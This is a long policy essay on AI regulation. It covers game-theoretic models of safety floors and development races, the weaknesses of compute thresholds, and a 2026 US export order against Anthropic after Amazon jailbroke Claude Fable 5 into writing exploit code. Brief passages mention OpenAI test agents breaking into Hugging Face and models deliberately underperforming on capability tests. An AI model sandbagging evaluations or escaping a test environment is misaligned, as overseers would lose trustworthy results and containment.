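Now suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for the finished product and none for the developer. This floor is below the 0.50 the market already delivers, but it lets the developer invest nothing and leave the specialist to raise safety from 0 to 0.49. The specialist earns 0.245 − 0.2401, or about 0.005, which is slightly better than walking away. The developer's payoff rises to 0.245, and safety falls to 0.49.

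The floor has this effect because it protects an idle developer. Without the floor, the specialist would have stopped at 0.25, and the developer would have earned only 0.125 by doing nothing.

At this split, only floors between 0.375 and 0.50 backfire. If the developer does nothing, it earns half the floor, which is more than 0.1875 once the floor exceeds 0.375. The specialist stays as long as half the floor is at least the floor squared, which is true up to 0.50. Within this range, safety drops to the floor itself, a loss of at most a quarter. A lower floor changes nothing. A floor of 0.50 or more cannot backfire, because it requires at least as much safety as the market would have supplied, but it can still hurt the specialist. With a floor of 0.60, the developer invests about 0.05, just enough to keep the specialist from leaving, and the specialist earns nothing. Above 2.0, the companies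 make no product.

The maximum safety loss of a quarter applies only when the companies split revenue equally. If the developer keeps 20% of the revenue, the harmful floors begin at 0.45 and reduce safety by at most a tenth. If it keeps 80%, they begin at about 0.30 and can reduce safety by nearly 40%. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some floor on the specialist reduces safety at every split except those where one company takes all the revenue.

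In the paper's version of the example, the companies bargain over how to split the revenue after the regulator announces the safety floor of 0.49. The developer then gets 88% of the revenue, invests 0.245 and earns 0.370, while the specialist earns nothing. Renegotiation restores nearly all of the developer's effort, but final safety is still 0.49.

### Rules that both companies would welcome

In the same game, however, if the regulator sets a floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1.0 for the finished product, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they do without rules.

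| Floor | Developer's investment | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 on the finished product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 on the developer | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 on the developer and 1.0 on the finished product | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both companies prefer the last row to the first, but they can't reach it through an unenforced agreement. Each pays the full cost of its safety work but keeps only half the revenue, so each does too little. Suppose they agree on 0.5 and 1.0. Once the developer has invested its 0.5, the specialist does better by stopping at 0.75, where it earns 0.3125 instead of 0.25. The developer would then earn 0.125, less than it would without the deal, so it won't agree. A law with penalties lets each company rely on the other's promise, an arrangement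 economists call a commitment device.

Laufer and colleagues show that raising both floors slightly above the unregulated levels benefits both companies unless one takes all the revenue. When they split revenue equally, floors of 0.75 and 1.5 return each company's profit to its unregulated level of 0.1875. Stricter floors make the product safer but reduce both companies' profits below that level.

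A company may therefore ask for regulation because it wants its business partners bound as well. The developer also has a more self-serving reason to lobby for duties that fall on its customers, since in the table it earns 0.245 under a weak rule on the specialist and 0.125 under a rule on itself alone. California's SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models put duties on developers, so they are less likely to backfire in this way than laws that regulate only particular uses of AI.

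### A market where the effect disappears

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that use it, such as travel agencies with customer chatbots. When a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. Both the provider and the firms can improve safety by collecting more training data. Under the paper's assumptions, a minimum safety standard for the firms' finished systems never reduces the provider's safety investment and sometimes increases it.

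Tsoy says the difference arises because Laufer and colleagues assume quadratic costs and don't model competition and bargaining directly. The cost assumption matters a great deal. In Tsoy's model, each unit of data costs the same, so a firm tops up the provider's work to the level it prefers, however little the provider has done. A floor below that level has no effect. The provider also negotiates its fees after investing, so it can charge firms for part of what its investment saves them. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the developer gets a fixed share of revenue and nothing for lowering the specialist's costs.

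Which assumption fits better probably depends on the hazard. A travel agency can buy more examples of bad legal advice at a fairly steady price. The agency would find it much harder to repair an AI model that readily helps with cyberattacks, because it has neither the staff nor full access to the model. For such hazards, rising costs seem more realistic, and so does the result that safety rules backfire. But Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, so its results are no reason to worry less about them. Even for ordinary accidents, Tsoy finds that an overly strict floor may lead firms to give up the AI model, and an overly strict audit requirement may drive the provider out of the market.

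### When developers race each other

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models competition between frontier developers as a race to dominate some field of AI. A careful developer takes safety precautions, which reduce its payoff in every round, and moves at speed 1. A careless one skips them and moves at a higher speed *s*. The first to finish takes a large prize, and developers who tie share it. With probability *p*, a developer that ignored safety throughout suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy whoever is doing best, to determine which conduct spreads.

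In a short race, the prize matters far more than anything a developer earns along the way. Two careless developers reach it *s* times as fast as two careful ones but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. As a pair, they are therefore better off being careful if

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Careful conduct spreads by imitation only if

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

The 3 comes from counting halves of the prize. A careless developer wins the whole prize against a careful rival and half of it against another careless one, which makes three halves. A careful developer wins half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one.

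If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two boundaries are disaster risks of 33% and 78%. At a risk of 60%, two careless developers can each expect 60% of what two careful ones would get. But a developer that turns careless while its rival stays careful can expect 120%, so carelessness spreads and leaves everyone worse off. Regulation helps between the boundaries. Above 78%, developers are careful anyway. Below 33%, they gain more from speed than they lose through disasters, so a rule that slows them destroys value.

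In that last case, the rule makes developers more careful, so it doesn't backfire. But by Han and colleagues' measure, the lost benefit still leaves the world worse off than the default.

Regulation helps in a wider range of conditions as more developers join a short race, because a single careless entrant is enough to beat all the careful ones. In a long race, where the prize is remote and everyday income matters more, developers tend to be careful without being required to. When the risk is low, they may even be more careful than is good for them as a group, and Han and colleagues would then have regulators encourage risk-taking. A regulator that misjudged the length of the race could therefore discourage risk-taking when it should encourage it, or the reverse.

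### Sanctions, rewards and pledges

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) models careful developers who can slow down careless rivals, for instance by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to collaborate, but who lose some of their own speed by doing so. In the middle range of risk, this reduced careless conduct, and could do so even when punishing slowed a developer as much as being punished. When the risk was low, punishment that slowed rivals a lot and the punisher only a little suppressed fast development that would have benefited the group. Rewards for careful developers avoided this harm but usually did less good where safety was lacking. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while the risk is unknown, and that sanctions may work better once a regulator can tell that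 the risk is high.

In their model, it made no difference in a short race if regulators sometimes caught careless developers and took away a round's income, because the prize was so much larger. Only changes in speed mattered. By this reasoning, an order that delays a release would deter developers far more than a fine under SB 53, whose maximum of $1 million per violation looks small beside the revenue of the companies it covers.

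A regulator who cannot estimate the risk could instead rely on voluntary pledges. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), two developers may pledge to each other that they will be careful. Only those who break a pledge face punishment, either from the other party or from an institution, so developers who refuse to pledge are free to be careless. This produced the best outcome for the group at all three levels of risk. When speed was worth the risk, developers declined to pledge and raced openly. In the middle range, developers who pledged and punished cheats came to dominate, partly because they stopped being careful when a rival refused to pledge. Han and colleagues report similar safety results for a version in which these developers stayed careful regardless.

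However, punishment has to be effective. In the model, some developers pledged and then cheated when punishing them hurt the punisher too much relative to the harm it did to them. The White House accord has this weakness because no court can enforce it. SB 53 resembles the model more closely in that it penalises developers for departing from safety frameworks they wrote themselves, but developers above its thresholds cannot opt out.

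### What happens without the assumptions

Laufer and colleagues assume that customers pay for safety. If they didn't, unregulated safety in the basic game would be zero, and a minimum standard couldn't lower it. A standard can therefore backfire only if the market already supplies some safety. This gives people who trust the market to keep AI safe more reason to fear weak rules than people who think the market supplies almost no safety.

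The market may supply too little safety. Customers who trust a product tend to stop checking it, and *Trust or Check?* (2026), an evolutionary model that defines trust as reduced monitoring, describes how companies can then shift growing risks onto their users. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that firms also underinvest in safety research because it is expensive at the start and benefits rivals who didn't pay for it.

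Treating safety as a single number is a more serious simplification, because it implies that a specialist can make up for whatever the developer left undone. No specialist could have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because no customer had yet received the model involved. Laufer and colleagues also solved a version in which companies invest in performance as well as safety, and weak floors still backfired. But in that version too, companies can do harm only through a finished product.

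Weak enforcement makes backfiring less likely. Under the floor of 0.49, a specialist that obeys earns 0.005, while one that ignores the law and stops at 0.25 earns 0.0625. A developer that suspects cheating therefore gains from doing nothing only if it puts the chance of compliance above about 52%. But if the developer does nothing and the specialist cheats, safety falls to 0.25, half of what the market would have supplied. Cheating also weakens the commitment device. If the developer obeys its floor of 0.5 and the specialist ignores its floor of 1.0, safety still rises to 0.75, but the developer earns less than it would without regulation.

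In all of these models, companies make decisions based on their own gains and losses, and most of the results leave out harm to the public. Han and colleagues did test disasters that also hit the other racers, and their conclusions for short races held. Focusing on the racers is partly justified because, according to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), many of the worst risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users. But Hugging Face was neither OpenAI's rival in the test nor its customer.

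Suppose that in the race model a disaster also harms the public, by nine times the value of the prize. At a speed of 1.5, carelessness then benefits society only if the risk is below about 3%, instead of 33%. Developers do not bear the public's loss, so they are still careless at risks up to 78%, and regulation helps across almost all of that range. (The public may also gain from faster progress, which would raise the 3% threshold.) The claim that sanctions do harm when risk is low therefore holds only if the risk is very low or the disaster would be small. Likewise, floors so strict that they cost Laufer and colleagues' two companies money could still be worth having.

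The warning against regulating only the specialist is more robust. It applies whenever the developer can leave work undone, the law compels the specialist to do it, and costs make the specialist a poor substitute. It is also easy to act on, because a regulator can put a duty on the developer too. Setting the floor above the level the market would reach is a sound remedy in theory, but the regulator would have to know that level, and it may rise after the law has passed.

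Little of the evidence in these papers comes from real companies. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 simulated games, which show where safety rules backfire under their assumptions but not whether the assumptions are true. Han and colleagues built their race model because data on the AI race were hard to obtain. Their work on pledges cites experiments in which commitments helped people cooperate, but the participants knew which behaviour was best for the group, and AI developers often don't. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are compatible with the race model if earlier incidents convinced the companies that the risk was higher than they had thought, but embarrassment or fear of regulation would explain the pauses just as well.

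A law that applied only to businesses using an AI model, and required slightly less safety work than they already do, would be a much better test. Laufer and colleagues' game implies that developers of general-purpose AI might then cut their safety work for those uses, while Tsoy's model implies that they would not. Checking which is right would take data on developers' safety spending before and after the law, which a disclosure rule could require them to report.

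## Rules that aim at the wrong thing or go out of date

Nobody can directly measure how dangerous an AI model is, so regulators use a proxy that tends to rise with danger, which in most frontier AI laws is training compute. But the link between compute and danger is loose and shifts every year, while a compute threshold written into a statute stays the same until someone amends it.

A law that relies on a poor measure is worse than the default only if it also does damage, for example by pulling safety staff away from more useful work, delaying products that would have helped people, or convincing voters that the problem has been dealt with.

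### The case for counting computation

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as a first filter. Under scaling laws, models trained with more compute predict their data better. Better prediction tends to bring more capability, and a more capable model can do more damage if it fails or somebody misuses it. None of these links is exact, so Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They still prefer it because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small companies and universities. At the rental prices they assumed, a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million.

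Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, and California later used the same one. In mid-2024 no developer had officially reported a model trained with that much compute, so the order's reporting duties applied only to future models. The EU's threshold of 10^25 covered a few existing models, probably including OpenAI's GPT-4.

Hooker (2024) objects in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that none of these policies came with an explanation of why its number should not be higher or lower. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and better data and training methods let small models overtake large ones. One of Hooker's examples is Aya 23, which easily outperforms BLOOM with 4.5% as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The example is weaker than it looks,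 because a small model can train for a long time, so fewer parameters does not necessarily mean less training compute. But Hooker also points out that models far below either threshold already produce toxic text and leak private data.

Hooker led a research group at Cohere, the developer of Aya, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* makes much the same argument to policymakers. Cohere has an interest in the outcome, but it isn't obvious that it would benefit from dropping compute thresholds. A company with smaller models is exempt under a compute threshold and might lose that exemption if the threshold were replaced. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the critics' alternatives would hurt startups, because a threshold keeps regulators from demanding tests of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous.

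The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because much depends on what a rule requires for models above the threshold. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds for duties such as registration, which are a light burden and let the government know who is building what. Rules that stop a company from deploying a model would need a careful weighing of benefits and drawbacks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure above its threshold, so a badly placed threshold does limited harm. In a licensing law, the same threshold could keep a harmless model off the market.

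### How fast a threshold erodes

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. To estimate how quickly, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). They assumed that, for models built by the same method, capability *C* rises with the logarithm of training compute *F*:

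*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the gain from extra computation and *b* is the quality of the method. *k* averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell about sixfold a year (exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9).

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls tenfold in 1/log₁₀ *r* years. A developer can then use 10^25 FLOP to build what once took 10^26.

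| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Where the rate comes from | Time for a tenfold fall | FLOP needed after three years, starting from 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bottom of the main range | Never | 10^26 |
| Threefold | Bottom of the range on a second measure | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Sixfold | Main central estimate | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Ninefold | Central estimate on the second measure | 1.0 years | 1.4 × 10^23 |
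| Fiftyfold | Top of the main range | 0.6 years | 8 × 10^20 |

The second measure tracks the models with the most efficient methods at each date instead of the most capable ones. The ranges are wide mainly because *k* is uncertain. Two Llama generations imply a fall of four- or fivefold a year and the third implies twentyfold, which Ho and colleagues find suspicious. They also assume that methods improve equally fast for small and large training runs. Their scale leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so it may be a poor guide to how quickly the computation needed for a dangerous skill falls.

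*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that algorithmic efficiency in image recognition had already improved 25-fold between 2012 and 2018, or roughly 1.7-fold a year. But to write a schedule of falling thresholds into law, a legislature would have to choose a rate, and the estimates range from one so slow that the threshold would never need changing to one so fast that it would be out of date within months.

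The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year. The leading developers' models therefore stay above a fixed threshold, and more and more ordinary models pass it too. In July 2024, one model available in the EU had officially passed 10^25 FLOP, and outsiders estimated that a few others had. By April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

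A fixed threshold can become both too high and too low. Models with capabilities that worried lawmakers in 2023 fall below it, while models unremarkable by current standards exceed it. Lowering the threshold would fix the first problem but worsen the second.

Which problem matters more depends on the danger. A new and unexpected capability will probably appear first in one of the largest models, and a threshold that rises with those models will catch it. But skill at a known kind of cyberattack later spreads to cheaper models, which such a threshold can miss. Heim and Koessler add that defenders may have adapted by then, so they treat the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall.

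### Capability that the count leaves out

According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, took 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers have since found ways to add capability that take less compute. OpenAI's o1 is probably GPT-4o with extra training in step-by-step reasoning and more compute for each answer. It scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute used in pre-training.

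Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a large "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. If a company uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train the teacher and 5 × 10^24 to train the student, a rule that counts only the student's training will miss a model whose ability comes mostly from the larger run. Tools such as a web browser or a coding environment can raise performance further without any training.

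Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute toward the threshold. They expected improvements made after pre-training to be worth perhaps 5 to 20 times as much training compute, but not to move a model ahead several generations. Their advice is now outdated. Epoch AI reports that compute for reasoning training has grown about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. Moving the threshold would not fix the problem, because researchers don't know how much each kind of training adds or how the kinds interact.

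The case for using a threshold as a first filter has held up better, since the most capable models will probably still come from the companies that spend the most. The gaps in what the threshold counts also do little harm by themselves. Developers might distil models to stay below a threshold, but they already do so because small models are faster and cheaper to run.

### Effort drawn towards listed dangers

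A law can do more damage inside the companies it covers. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn illustrated this in a 2023 set of short fictional stories, *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*. In one, a safety researcher learns that a new model is slightly worse at recognising faces with tattoos or heavy piercings. She considers this trivial and wants to keep exploring what else the model can do. Everyone involved knows the rules are out of date, but the regulator won't approve the release until the company fixes the fault, so her manager orders her to work on nothing else.

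In the second story, an agency refuses computing power for a harmless study of how models work, while it approves huge training runs for companies whose requests fit its forms. In the third, a harsh American ban moves research to countries that care less about safety. In the last, a law requires a licence for models above a compute threshold, which wipes out useful open-source models and leaves three companies in control of the economy. These stories illustrate an argument and are not evidence for it, and 1a3orn doesn't expect all of them to come true.

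The first story depends on where the compliance staff come from. Suppose a law creates work for ten people, each of whom prevents one unit of harm by running the required tests. Each would have prevented two units by doing open-ended research instead. If the developer moves all ten from research, it gains ten units of safety and loses twenty. If it hires six new people and moves four, it gains ten and loses eight. With these numbers, the law reduces safety only if more than half of the compliance staff come from research.

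Nobody outside the companies can tell which case is typical. SB 53 is still new, and developers don't usually publish how their safety staff divide their time. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the European Commission asked more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures in late August. Writing the answers may have taken staff time away from testing models. The Commission could find out by asking about this in its next round of questions.

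A detailed list of required tests is more likely to aim at the wrong thing or go out of date than SB 53, which lets each developer write its own safety framework. A list drawn up in 2023 would probably not have required OpenAI to stop 1,200 test agents from messaging one another. But OpenAI's staff, who were free to set their own priorities, did not prevent it either.

### What a stricter drug law cost

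In the early 1960s, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in many countries. It never reached the American market because a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withheld approval under the existing law. Congress tightened the law anyway in 1962. Manufacturers now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and a drug no longer went on sale automatically if the FDA failed to object in time. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so the new effectiveness requirement addressed a different problem.

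Sam Peltzman's 1973 study, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation: The 1962 Drug Amendments*, found that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell from about 40 before the amendments to about 16 after them. Peltzman used the size of the drug market to predict how many would have appeared without the amendments, and he attributed nearly all of the shortfall to the amendments. He found little evidence that they had kept ineffective drugs away from patients. He estimated that consumers lost about as much as they would have from a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases.

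Later researchers disputed how much of the decline in new drugs was due to the law. Introductions had begun to fall before 1962, and a simple count gives a minor variation on an old drug the same weight as a breakthrough. In 1978 Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened anyway, the American law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, which is still a large effect. Peltzman may also have underestimated the law's benefits, since an official review of about 3,400 drug products from before 1962 judged nearly a third of them ineffective.

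The drug evidence applies to licensing frontier AI but hardly at all to disclosure rules. An official who approves a harmful product faces public anger, while people who would have benefited from a delayed one seldom learn of their loss. A licensing authority therefore has reason to be too slow. In AI, the delayed product might be a model that would have found flaws in hospital software before criminals did. But a frontier model can harm people who never used it, while a bad drug mainly harms those who take it, so AI licensing justifies more delay than Peltzman's calculation would.

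### False security and stronger laws

Critics also say that a weak law creates a false sense of security and reduces support for a stronger one, two claims that need different evidence. False security means that people drop precautions because they trust the rule, a worry Governor Newsom raised when he vetoed SB 1047. The EU's threshold may encourage this, because a hospital could take the absence of a "systemic risk" label to mean that a model is safe. Even then, patients would be worse off only if the checks the hospital dropped had protected them more than the law does. A disclosure law is less likely to have this effect, because it does not certify that a model is safe.

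Once legislators have passed a weak law, they may consider the job done and not pass a better one. The usual reply is that weak rules give officials expertise and can be tightened later. For example, because of the Act, the Commission now has safety information from more than 30 companies and a scientific panel of 60 experts to advise it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI partly over how the industry was heading towards regulation, proposed a minimal rule in the discussion under Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024). Companies would tell the public what their internal systems can do and why they believe the systems are safe, so that everyone could see if the reasons were poor. He accepted that regulation often goes badly, but compared it to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, distrusts such reasoning. He argues that people who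 expect disaster should be careful not to make things worse, because their best hope is that they are wrong. His warning applies most to drastic measures, and less to Kokotajlo's reporting rule, which would be easy to repeal.

History gives some support to the idea that laws grow stronger. American drug law required honest labels in 1906, proof of safety in 1938 and proof of effectiveness in 1962. But the second and third steps each took decades and followed disasters. Psychologists have also tested whether people who agree to a small request become more willing to grant a larger one. A 1983 review of the experiments by Beaman and colleagues found mixed results, and legislatures may not behave like individuals.

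The evidence from the EU is mixed. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus law made the first substantive changes to the AI Act. It postponed duties for many high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. It also banned two uses of AI to make intimate or child abuse imagery, and gave the EU's AI Office powers to inspect companies and impose continuing penalties, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses the changes as mostly cosmetic and a way for Brussels to buy time. That may be fair to the postponed duties, but the new powers make the law stricter. Reduced appetite for further regulation therefore looks like a serious danger when a weak law displaces a stronger one that could have passed, and a speculative danger otherwise.

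### Updating clauses, expiry dates and capability triggers

The AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that doesn't require reopening the Act itself. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. A review was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the computation needed for a given capability fell by about 70% between July and April.

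Agreeing on an update is hard because governments and experts want different things from it. France and Germany asked for a higher threshold to relieve local companies, while improved methods are a reason to lower it. California's clause is weaker because a state department recommends new definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes letting regulators revise thresholds quickly. That would help, but an official with this power can also use it to favour one company.

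A formula would remove that discretion. Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and Heim and Koessler mention one set at a tenth of the largest model's training compute. Under the second formula, if the largest run grew from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, a rival's model at 5 × 10^26 would no longer be covered, even though it was no safer. A developer also couldn't be sure before training whether its model would be covered.

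Expiry dates force a legislature to review a law, but they also let opponents kill it by doing nothing. In July 2023 Congress failed to renew a programme of security standards for high-risk chemical plants, so federal inspectors lost their authority over those plants. It would be safer to let only the law's threshold expire, and have a regulator set a new one if legislators miss the deadline. Even a firm timetable can slip. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the EU postponed its high-risk duties because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up authorities.

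A capability trigger applies duties to a model that can do something dangerous, such as help to build a biological weapon. This trigger is closer to what regulators care about, but they can test for a capability only once training is under way. Failing to find a capability doesn't prove that it is absent, and a company can choose easy tests. Some models may also deliberately underperform on the tests. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds that capability tests miss unknown kinds of failure, and so favors compute as the primary threshold.

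Most of these weaknesses matter less if regulators use compute to choose which models to examine and test results to set what developers must do. The AI Act comes close to this. The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can contest the presumption of systemic risk with evidence about the model's capabilities, as Technology's Legal Edge explains, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Lawmakers could also regulate whole organisations, as Epoch AI suggests, so that they need not define a model or count its training compute. SB 53 already does this in part through its revenue test.

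Mandatory capability tests can also be dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, so a law that required more such tests without requiring secure conditions could cause the kind of accident it was meant to prevent. Lawmakers who adopt a capability trigger should therefore also set containment standards for the tests.

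## Executive action without published standards

A compute threshold can go out of date because legislators are slow to change it. An official with broad discretion can respond to a new danger within hours, but developers can't tell what is allowed unless the official publishes the standards. US officials used such discretion against Anthropic twice in 2026.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked most requests related to hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave access only to a small group of trusted partners so they could find and fix weaknesses in software.

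Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that users could jailbreak the models, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down because of a "national security threat" (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

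The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Willison (2026) recorded in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that Fable 5 stopped answering his test script at 9:59 p.m.

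Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and applied "until further notice", but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. It was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A section of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets Commerce require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither ground fits the order well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order also barred Canadians, and it is doubtful that using a model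 counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user receives only answers, not the model's weights or code, and that Commerce had classified cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

The Commerce Department imposed a licensing requirement on a single company ten days after Trump's June executive order disclaimed any authority to create such a requirement.

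According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that issues such letters, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to. He said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When a representative asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

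### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on it, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

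By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The company promised the government early access to future models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to help develop a voluntary industry-wide standard.

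The technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it do not appear to be public, although four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for them on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). The government's concern may have gone beyond the jailbreak. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials suspected China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic told reporters that the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company, according to Fortune (2026).

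### Speed and secrecy

The government had reasons to hurry. Once somebody finds a way around a public model's safeguards, the method can spread online within hours, while an ordinary regulation takes months of drafting and public comment. The government also had reasons for secrecy, because publishing the evidence could have given attackers the technique or revealed what American intelligence knew about China.

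Officials also say they tried persuasion first. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw. Anthropic maintained that the bypass was narrow and not a serious risk.

These arguments support a fast order with a confidential explanation, but not withholding the written evidence from Anthropic, whose engineers had to fix the flaw. Amodei had discussed the bypass with officials by phone, so the company knew roughly what the dispute was about, but it says the government gave it only verbal evidence. Urgency also can't explain why the public had no official account of the danger 18 days later, when the new classifier was already blocking the technique.

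### Was it worse than the default?

Without the order, Fable 5 would have stayed online, and Anthropic might have fixed the bypass more slowly or left it alone. How much harm the order prevented therefore depends on what the bypass gave attackers that they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and says that all of them could produce the same exploit code. If so, the shutdown took almost nothing away from attackers. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has a stake in these findings, and someone might have developed a minor bypass into a serious one. But the government has published nothing that contradicts the tests.

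The harms are easier to see. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to protect their software lost it for at least two weeks, and Axios reports that the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. Legion, a legal technology company with developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" (The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026)). This is a litigant's claim and is probably exaggerated, because Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

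The order also disrupted safety work. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign researchers could not legally use either model, even to look for further flaws. Nobody has published how many safety staff this affected. Other staff spent part of June building a classifier against a technique that, if the company's tests are right, gave attackers nothing new. This resembles 1a3orn's story of a researcher ordered to fix a trivial fault. But the dispute also led Anthropic to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock and give the government more access for testing, and both changes may prevent something worse later.

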